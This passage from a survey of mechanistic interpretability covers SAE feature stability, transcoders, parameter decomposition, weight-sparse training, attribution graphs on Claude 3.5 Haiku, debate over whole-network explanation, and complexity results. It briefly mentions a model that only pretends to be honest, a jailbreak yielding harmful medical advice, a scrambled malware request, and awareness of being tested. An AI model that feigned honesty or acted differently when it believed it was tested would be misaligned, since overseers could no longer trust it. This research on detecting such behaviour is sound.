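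In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is higher than the 30% for Llama, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the model, the size of the SAE and the rule for matching features all differ.

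Removing the unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Unstable features more often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. Suppose one SAE describes three dimensions with the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses a feature in the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Its cosine similarity with each of the first three is 0.58, so it would count as new even though it lies in the same space. In such a region, the network may have no preferred set of directions for an SAE to find. Locatello and colleagues identified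 a similar problem for the axes of image generators.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test of whether features reveal learned computation should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, a judge model could match descriptions to features about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When the researchers replaced a trained model's usual representation of each token with random noise, the scores fell close to chance.

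In random networks, the features mostly responded to one or a few tokens in both early and late layers, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also found many features that responded to single tokens, such as "file", and could not make much sense of the others.

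A label such as "fires on the word 'file'" can be true of a random network, because information about the input survives random calculations. In that case, the label describes the text and nothing the network has learned. Heap and colleagues show that a high readability score is therefore weak evidence that features reflect the network's own computation, though the features of trained networks may still do so. Evidence about a feature's effects is stronger. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, even though the SAE had never received any information about the model's output.

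### Imitating a layer

An SAE describes activations but not the calculation that produces them. A transcoder addresses this by imitating a layer. It receives the layer's input x and learns to predict its output y. In its simplest form, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ·x + bₑ)

ŷ = W_d·f + b_d

and training minimises the average of |y − ŷ|² plus the same penalty on active features. A person can then trace how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer at a time, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

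However, a transcoder can learn to produce the right output in the wrong way. For the toy network, these two features would work:

f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

ŷ = f1 + f2

| x1 | x2 | f1 | f2 | ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is correct, at most one feature is active at a time, and the features have the simple labels "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on". But f1 + f2 equals |x1 − x2|. This is the familiar false account of the toy network, and it gives the wrong output when both inputs are 0.5.

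Training would even favour the false account, because both accounts have no error on the four rows and the false one has a smaller activation penalty. Its features have a total activation of 2 over those rows, compared with 6 for the network's own neurons when they are rescaled so that their output weights have a size of 1. More varied training inputs would expose this mistake, but nobody can try every input to a large model.

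Researchers have applied cross-layer transcoders to commercial language models. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), these transcoders do not fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to. The general connections between their features are also so noisy that researchers have to study one prompt at a time to get a clean circuit.

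### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid substitutes and divide the network's own weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that measures how far its input points in one direction, V, and outputs that amount in another direction, U. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate calculations that overlap in superposition.

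The aim is to find pieces of which only a few matter on any one input. The researchers count pieces as unneeded only if removing any combination of them, fully or partly, doesn't change the model's output.

The toy network shows why the combinations matter. Both of its neurons add up x1 and x2, so we can split the first set of weights into piece A, which carries x1 to both neurons, and piece B, which carries x2. When both inputs are on, the output should be 0:

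| Pieces kept | Output when both inputs are on |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing both pieces leaves the right answer by accident. If we only tested removing them together, we would conclude that neither matters. Under the strict rule, both are needed because removing either one alone changes the output.

In a language model, a separate network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, as a number g from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1. A needed piece stays as it is, while a removable one can stay, shrink or disappear. If 100 pieces are removable, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways just to keep or remove them, so training cannot try them all. It tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. The training loss has five parts:

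- the change in the model's predictions under random combinations
- the change under the most damaging combinations that the search finds
- a penalty on the number of pieces each token needs
- an extra penalty on pieces that many tokens need
- a penalty on the size of the remainder Δ

The extra penalty makes the method more likely to split pieces that have several functions. In some decompositions, a piece had taken part in two unrelated calculations, one when its input pointed along V and the other when it pointed the opposite way, much like a neuron whose two poles have different functions.

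### Ten thousand pieces of a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The method could have used up to 38,912 pieces but used 9,972. An average token needed 205 of them.

These numbers are small for an account that includes attention. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the total number of pieces. At ten seconds each, a person could read the descriptions of all the pieces in 28 hours, and of the pieces behind a single token in 34 minutes.

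The pieces also make sense individually. In one attention layer, one piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another responds to the word "it". Most pieces in this part of the network span several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only fragments of them. In one test, a judge model had to pick the odd one out among several texts. The pieces did about as well as transcoder features on this test, provided the researchers ignored cases in which a piece was only slightly necessary.

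The reconstruction is much less complete:

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row is the fairest test of the claim that 205 pieces account for a token, because all the other pieces are off. The typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The result is better in the third row, where the random reductions leave the supposedly unneeded pieces partly on, so those pieces still contribute something. Recovering 8–27% compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, since the GPT-4 experiment replaced only one layer, but GPT-4 is a far larger model.

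The strict rule also fails if the search for damaging combinations goes on long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes:

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of "unneeded" pieces therefore matter a great deal. The researchers do not think a good decomposition has to withstand every search, because a search can add up tiny amounts of interference that would almost never combine in practice. They are not sure how much robustness is enough, but they expect they can improve on this result.

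The method did avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The pieces also gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same goal.

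Knowing a piece's job can be enough to change it. The researchers rewrote one piece so that the model completed emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this better and with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that seemed to suit their method.

Even a perfect set of pieces would leave some things unexplained. Neurons combine the pieces from one matrix through nonlinear functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study these interactions. They describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete. The network that determines which pieces are needed is also a transformer, and nobody has explained how it does this.

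### Training a network to be readable

Researchers could also avoid the problem by training networks with simpler parts. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. It did not work, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2 = 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions on average, so training favours it even though there is no superposition.

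Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections. They also required about three-quarters of the activations to be zero. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

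For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when the rest of the network was held at its average values. Among models of equal overall ability, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit is fairly well separated from others.

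Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. They were right, and such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence for their explanation, because they used it to predict a failure on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit.

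These three circuits were chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. Only some parts had a single meaning across all the training text.

### Can a single weight have a label?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models without choosing tasks first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short computer programs that tried to identify those places from the text. These programs avoid the vagueness that Huang and colleagues criticised in ordinary labels.

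To test a program, they removed the weight, then restored it only at the positions the program picked, and then only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it at the picked positions reduces the increase to 0.0002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it at the other positions recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80, and the label passes if the score is at least 0.75. The program may not pick more than half of all positions, which rules out labels such as "always".

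The table shows the share of tested nonzero MLP weights that had a passing label. The last column is stricter and counts only labels whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | On the text used to write the label | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
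| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps. The two models trained on stories have the same design, but the sparse one does six times as well on the strictest test. In the sparse models, the share of labels that pass falls only modestly on new text, so the low figures in the last column come mainly from the stricter test. In Pythia-70m, new text alone cuts the share by more than half. About 99% of the weights in the code model are zero and need no explanation, so the weights without a reliable label make up less than 1% of the total, but they perform most of the model's computation. Some of them may have a label that the search missed, and others have effects too small to measure.

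The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as for dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes a model more readable but less capable. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

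They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about when to end a line of code with a colon.

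### How the methods compare

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Readability | Largest model reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations at chosen points, but not the calculations between them | 79–94.5% of one layer's benefit in a tiny model; 10% of training compute for one layer of GPT-4 | Median rating of 12 out of 14, but features of untrained networks can also look readable | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet by January 2025 |
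| Transcoders | MLP layers; attention only partly | Can imitate a layer by a different calculation | Similar to weight pieces | Commercial language models |
| Parameter decomposition | All attention and MLP weight matrices | 8–27% of training compute; fails under a long search | Similar to transcoder features | 67 million parameters |
| Weight-sparse training | The whole network, because there is no substitute | Exact for the sparse model, but uncertain for any dense model it is meant to explain | Very small circuits for simple tasks; 10–15% of nonzero weights have a reliable label | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

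The methods that have been applied to the largest models replace the network's calculations with something else, while the methods that stay closest to the weights have worked only on small models. This could change as parameter decomposition improves, because its design doesn't limit it to small networks. Weight-sparse training faces a more basic obstacle, which is the amount of compute it needs.

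A better set of parts can also be too large for a person to read through. The SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 has 16 million features, and reading a description of each one at ten seconds apiece would take more than 44,000 hours.

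## Do explanations of single inputs add up to one of the whole network?

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so a full list of labels has 458,752 entries. But neurons also affect one another. A neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer, and 32 layers form 496 pairs, so the number of possible interactions is

496 × 14,336² ≈ 1.02 × 10¹¹

At ten seconds per pair, reading about all of them nonstop would take more than 32,000 years. Even that would not be enough, because parts can matter in combination, like the two pieces of the toy network that seemed unnecessary only when both were gone. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components requires testing every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. For just 40 neurons, that is about a trillion runs.

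Most of these interactions probably matter very little, but labels don't show which ones matter. Suppose a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and has neurons labelled "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". These labels are consistent with two different algorithms. The model may work out the state first and then the capital, or it may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, in which case the "Texas" neurons fire without affecting the answer.

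Researchers have therefore mapped interactions on one prompt at a time, when most features are inactive, in the hope of combining the maps later.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal parts influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has six steps:

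- Replace the MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
- Add a correction to each layer for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt.
- Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream.
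- Calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one.
- Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output.
- Group features with similar roles into "supernodes", by hand.

The corrections are needed because the transcoder alone is a poor substitute. Without them, the transcoder version of an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though the test excluded easy prompts where the model was more than 80% sure.

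Once the attention patterns and rescaling factors are frozen, the influence of feature s on feature t is

influence = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the combined strength of all the direct paths from s to t. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. If three earlier features contribute 4, 2 and −1, the total is 5, and a reader can see exactly where it came from. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model is guaranteed to behave like the original only on the prompt it was built for, because the corrections belong to that prompt.

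A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues show what removing parts costs for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the important input to the graph's nodes the remaining features account for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", it runs several calculations in parallel. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for 6 plus 9, which promotes sums ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the answer, for example as roughly 92, and the combined results produce 95.

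The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is a contribution p from the first number plus a contribution q from the second, so

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Consider a feature that adds one contribution from each of two numbers and fires when the total is above a threshold. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same combined value as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes 5. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

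To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6. Haiku then answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9+9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The graph correctly shows separate paths for the last digit and the rough size, but it does not predict every answer.

Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99. Even so, they made many mistakes when they labelled the features from ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for 6 plus 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the text.

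Lindsey and colleagues also used a graph to find out how Haiku answers the Dallas question. Haiku uses two paths at once, one through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the path through Texas does affect the answer.

### What a graph takes as given

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

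Frozen attention is one of the main limits, because the graph doesn't show why the model attends where it does. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph leaves this out. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the label "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step happens when the model determines where to attend.

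The corrections are a second limit because they appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. A safety researcher would most want to understand how the model handles unusual prompts like this one.

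Graphs also leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents facts about someone, it is partly because the "can't answer" features stayed off, and researchers have to know to add them to the graph.

Some of a graph's simplicity comes from the transcoder. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthen one another. If that also happens in the original model, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

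Broader tests gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph matched the effect of ablating the first feature fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When the researchers made the same changes in the corrected model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In tests of individual graphs, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and used the layer where the effect was largest, so those results are better evidence for the graphs' main paths than for their details.

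### Connections that hold on every prompt

Researchers could combine the graphs for many prompts into one if the same features played the same role on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such features on twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found none that was active on all twelve. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew.

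Another approach ignores prompts and reads the connections from the weights. The virtual weight between features s and t is

Vₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

where dₛ is the total vector that s adds to the residual stream before t reads it, and eₜ is the direction that t responds to. This number is the same on every input. It covers only the direct route through the stream, since connections through attention heads depend on where the heads attend.

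The difficulty is interference. All features share the residual stream, so almost every pair overlaps somewhat. Neurons have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a neuron in the last layer can receive input from 444,416 earlier neurons. If all their directions were random, a typical overlap would be 1/√4,096, or about 0.016 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the largest would be about 0.08. Several of that neuron's strongest connections could have arisen by chance.

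Such a connection never matters if the two features never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference a central issue in moving from single examples to the whole model. Their team studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it.

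Ignoring small weights does not solve the problem, because it can leave out important circuits. Work in the Transformer Circuits Thread found helpful and harmful connections at every size. The Thread also describes two better measures. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight affects what the model computes, and helpfulness measures how the loss changes when researchers ablate that weight alone. They can calculate helpfulness for only some of the weights.

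Ameisen and colleagues instead adjust each virtual weight for how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = Vₛₜ × (average of aₛ·aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Suppose feature t has an activation of 1 on ten tokens out of 1,000. Feature A has a virtual weight of 2 to t but is never active on those ten tokens, so its adjusted weight is 0. Feature B has a virtual weight of 0.5 to t, but its activation is 3 on all ten, so its adjusted weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

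The adjustment also removes some connections that matter. If feature C turns off t whenever C is active, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is 0, although C may be the main reason that t stays off. The averages come from a particular collection of text, so a connection that is never used there gets a weight of 0 even if an unusual prompt would activate it. The adjusted weights are therefore no longer independent of the input.

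The best results came from narrowing the subject to addition. When the researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, most of the remaining connections were readable. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8, among others. The graph for 36+59 was one case of a more general circuit. This is good evidence that explanations of single inputs can add up, but it comes from a subject whose possible inputs can all be listed.

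### When two explanations can be combined

An attribution graph shows how much each part contributed, but not the rule that determines the contribution. For the toy network's input (1, 1), a graph would show h1 adding 2 to the output and h2 subtracting 2. For (0, 1), it would show h1 adding 1. Neither graph contains the rule that h2 stays off until the sum passes 1. Bushnaq and colleagues criticize their own graphs, which they built from pieces of a model's weights, for the same omission. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

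They also explain why correct explanations of single inputs may not combine, using the example of a decomposition with a separate, invented piece for every input. In a very small version, a network multiplies its only input by 2. Someone splits this weight into three pieces, P = 2, Q = 2 and R = −2, and claims that P is needed only for the input 1, Q only for the input 3, and R never. The pieces add up to the real weight, as they should.

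| Pieces kept | Total weight | Output for 1 | Output for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P, to explain the input 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Q, to explain the input 3 | 2 | | 6 |
| P and Q, to explain both | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Each explanation gives the right output for its own input, but combined they give the wrong output for both inputs. They amount to a lookup table of past inputs and don't describe how the network multiplies.

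Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring the output to stay approximately the same whichever of the unneeded parts researchers remove or keep. Q fails because keeping it doubles the output for the input 1. If a decomposition passes, researchers can combine the parts needed for one input with those needed for another and still get approximately the right output for both. They could repeat this to explain a narrow task, then a broader one, and eventually the whole model.

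Anthropic's graphs lack this guarantee. Each graph uses corrections and frozen attention patterns specific to its prompt, so two graphs can't be combined into one model that runs on both prompts. The only model shared by all prompts is the uncorrected transcoder model, which matched the 18-layer model half the time.

The weight pieces of Bushnaq and colleagues don't fully pass the test either, and the researchers are unsure how strict it should be. If it is too lax, it allows explanations that don't combine, but if it is too strict, it excludes decompositions that most people would accept. They suggest requiring robustness only to the combinations that researchers are likely to use in practice. That is reasonable for editing a model but less reassuring for ruling out a rare failure, which may depend on a combination that nobody thought to try.

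### Automatic descriptions of graphs

Speed is a more practical obstacle. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph by hand. At that rate, reading the graphs for all 10,000 addition problems would take about 20,000 hours.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the work for graphs made of MLP neurons. Their system gives each neuron a profile with two parts: how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much it raised or lowered each likely next word. It then groups neurons by the similarity of their profiles:

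similarity = 2·i·o / (i + o)

where i is the similarity of their inputs and o is the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero. If i is 0.9 and o is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore end up together only if they respond to similar things and also have similar effects. A language model describes each group, and a second step scores the description by how well it predicts the profile.

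Profiles cover the whole prompt because nearby tokens are often not enough to explain why a neuron fires. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. Labels based on short excerpts may therefore miss much of what drives neurons in the other 29 layers.

On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. For descriptions of a group's effects, the automatic ones scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. The groups were not clearly separated, scoring 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers asked for 16 groups and 0.19 when they asked for 64. The system also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made the model give harmful medical advice, and changing their activations changed the model's behaviour.

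Birardi and Paulo group transcoder features by how they respond to several related prompts. For the Dallas question, they sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in a Gemma-2-2B graph into eight groups. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these groups, compared with 30% for a human-made version with 21 features.

They tested the groups by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states. Their groups succeeded for 40 states, the human-made groups for 38, and random features for none. Across all pairs of states, their method redirected 73% of answers. It redirected 78% on questions about who wrote a book, 42% on company founders and only 19% on painters' first names. Random features never redirected more than 8%. The groups clearly play some part in how the model finds its answers, but the size of that part varies by subject, even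 among questions with a similar two-step form.

### Is a whole-network account a sensible goal?

Some researchers still want to understand networks completely. Chris Olah argued in *The Next Five Hurdles* (2024) that superposition once blocked progress on other problems, but the remaining problems do not block one another, so researchers can work on them in parallel. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the goal in a 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's best argument is that two models can behave identically in every available test for different reasons. One may be honest while the other only pretends to be, and researchers who understood the models' mechanisms could tell them apart. Gao's team used this kind of understanding, on a small scale, to predict the bracket-closing error.

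Olah also gives a reason for doubt. A sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude has information about individual coffee shops and street corners there. Olah estimates at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests more than a billion features in all. Most would be so rare that current methods might never find them.

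In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend studying large-scale patterns in a model's activations instead of building up from small parts. The size of these models makes their case plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, takes up 16 gigabytes in its usual 16-bit format, as much as 16,000 books of a megabyte each.

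Their argument is strongest against an explanation that someone has to take in all at once. A person could still learn how a model retrieves facts about coffee shops without reading an entry for each shop. Such an account would not describe every unit, but people could use it. It also requires parts that people can study separately, and interference and frozen attention make that harder.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

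Neel Nanda, who leads the team, does not expect researchers to understand enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The best argument for the change is that researchers can mistake an appealing explanation for a true one, and a measurable task exposes the mistake. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this way.

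*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the measurable task gradually replaces the goal of understanding. Interpretability methods require more resources than methods that treat a model as a black box, so if both have to compete on the same test, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The objection has some force in cases like Gao's, where no available test can distinguish between two explanations, but it doesn't show that the ambitious programme will succeed.

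Cammarata's findings of October 2026 have not settled the dispute, because doubts like Jacob Hilton's concern the whole calculation, which no set of neuron labels covers. Readable neurons would help most with the first steps of building a graph, since researchers could use the network's own units, as ADAG does, instead of a transcoder that might work differently from the model. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, graphs made from neurons were clearly worse than those made from transcoder features, but better ways of estimating each neuron's contribution have since narrowed the gap. Readable neurons would still leave the problems of frozen attention, interference and the 10¹¹ pairs of neurons.

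## Is there a proof that a short complete explanation cannot exist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models with the weather and the brain, but this analogy proves nothing about what a short explanation could achieve. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that good explanations can be extremely hard to find, that most possible functions have no short description, and that almost any algorithm fits a network if the rules for matching them are loose enough. None of these results rules out a short, complete explanation of a particular trained model.

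### Hard questions about networks

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. It is in NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer that quickly, even if finding the evidence takes far longer. It is in coNP if the same is true of "no" answers. Σ₂ᵖ covers harder questions, which ask whether something exists that works in every case, and #P covers problems that ask how many solutions there are. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

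Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare types of model. Their models take an input x made of n entries, each 0 or 1, and give the answer f(x), which is also 0 or 1. A set S of entries is a sufficient reason for that answer if fixing those entries settles it:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every input z

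Here the entries in S come from x and the rest come from z. The altered toy network outputs 1 exactly when at least one input is on. When both inputs are on, x1 alone is a sufficient reason, because the output stays at 1 whatever x2 is.

The table shows how hard four questions are for a perceptron (a single weighted sum with a threshold), a decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) and a ReLU network:

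| Question about one input | Perceptron | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k entries change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of entries a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k entries? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some entries fixed, how many inputs get the answer 1? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

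If the classes differ as expected, no method can answer any of these questions quickly for every ReLU network, because ReLU neurons can reproduce any logic circuit. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and the toy network's h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2". Any hard problem about logical formulas can therefore be restated as a problem about networks.

Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further unproved assumption, the first question in the table is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, when the networks' weights have few digits.

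These theorems are about how much work a computer must do, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the same as human understanding. A computer might need years to find a sufficient reason that a person could read in a second. The reason would also name only entries of the input, not anything that happens inside the network.
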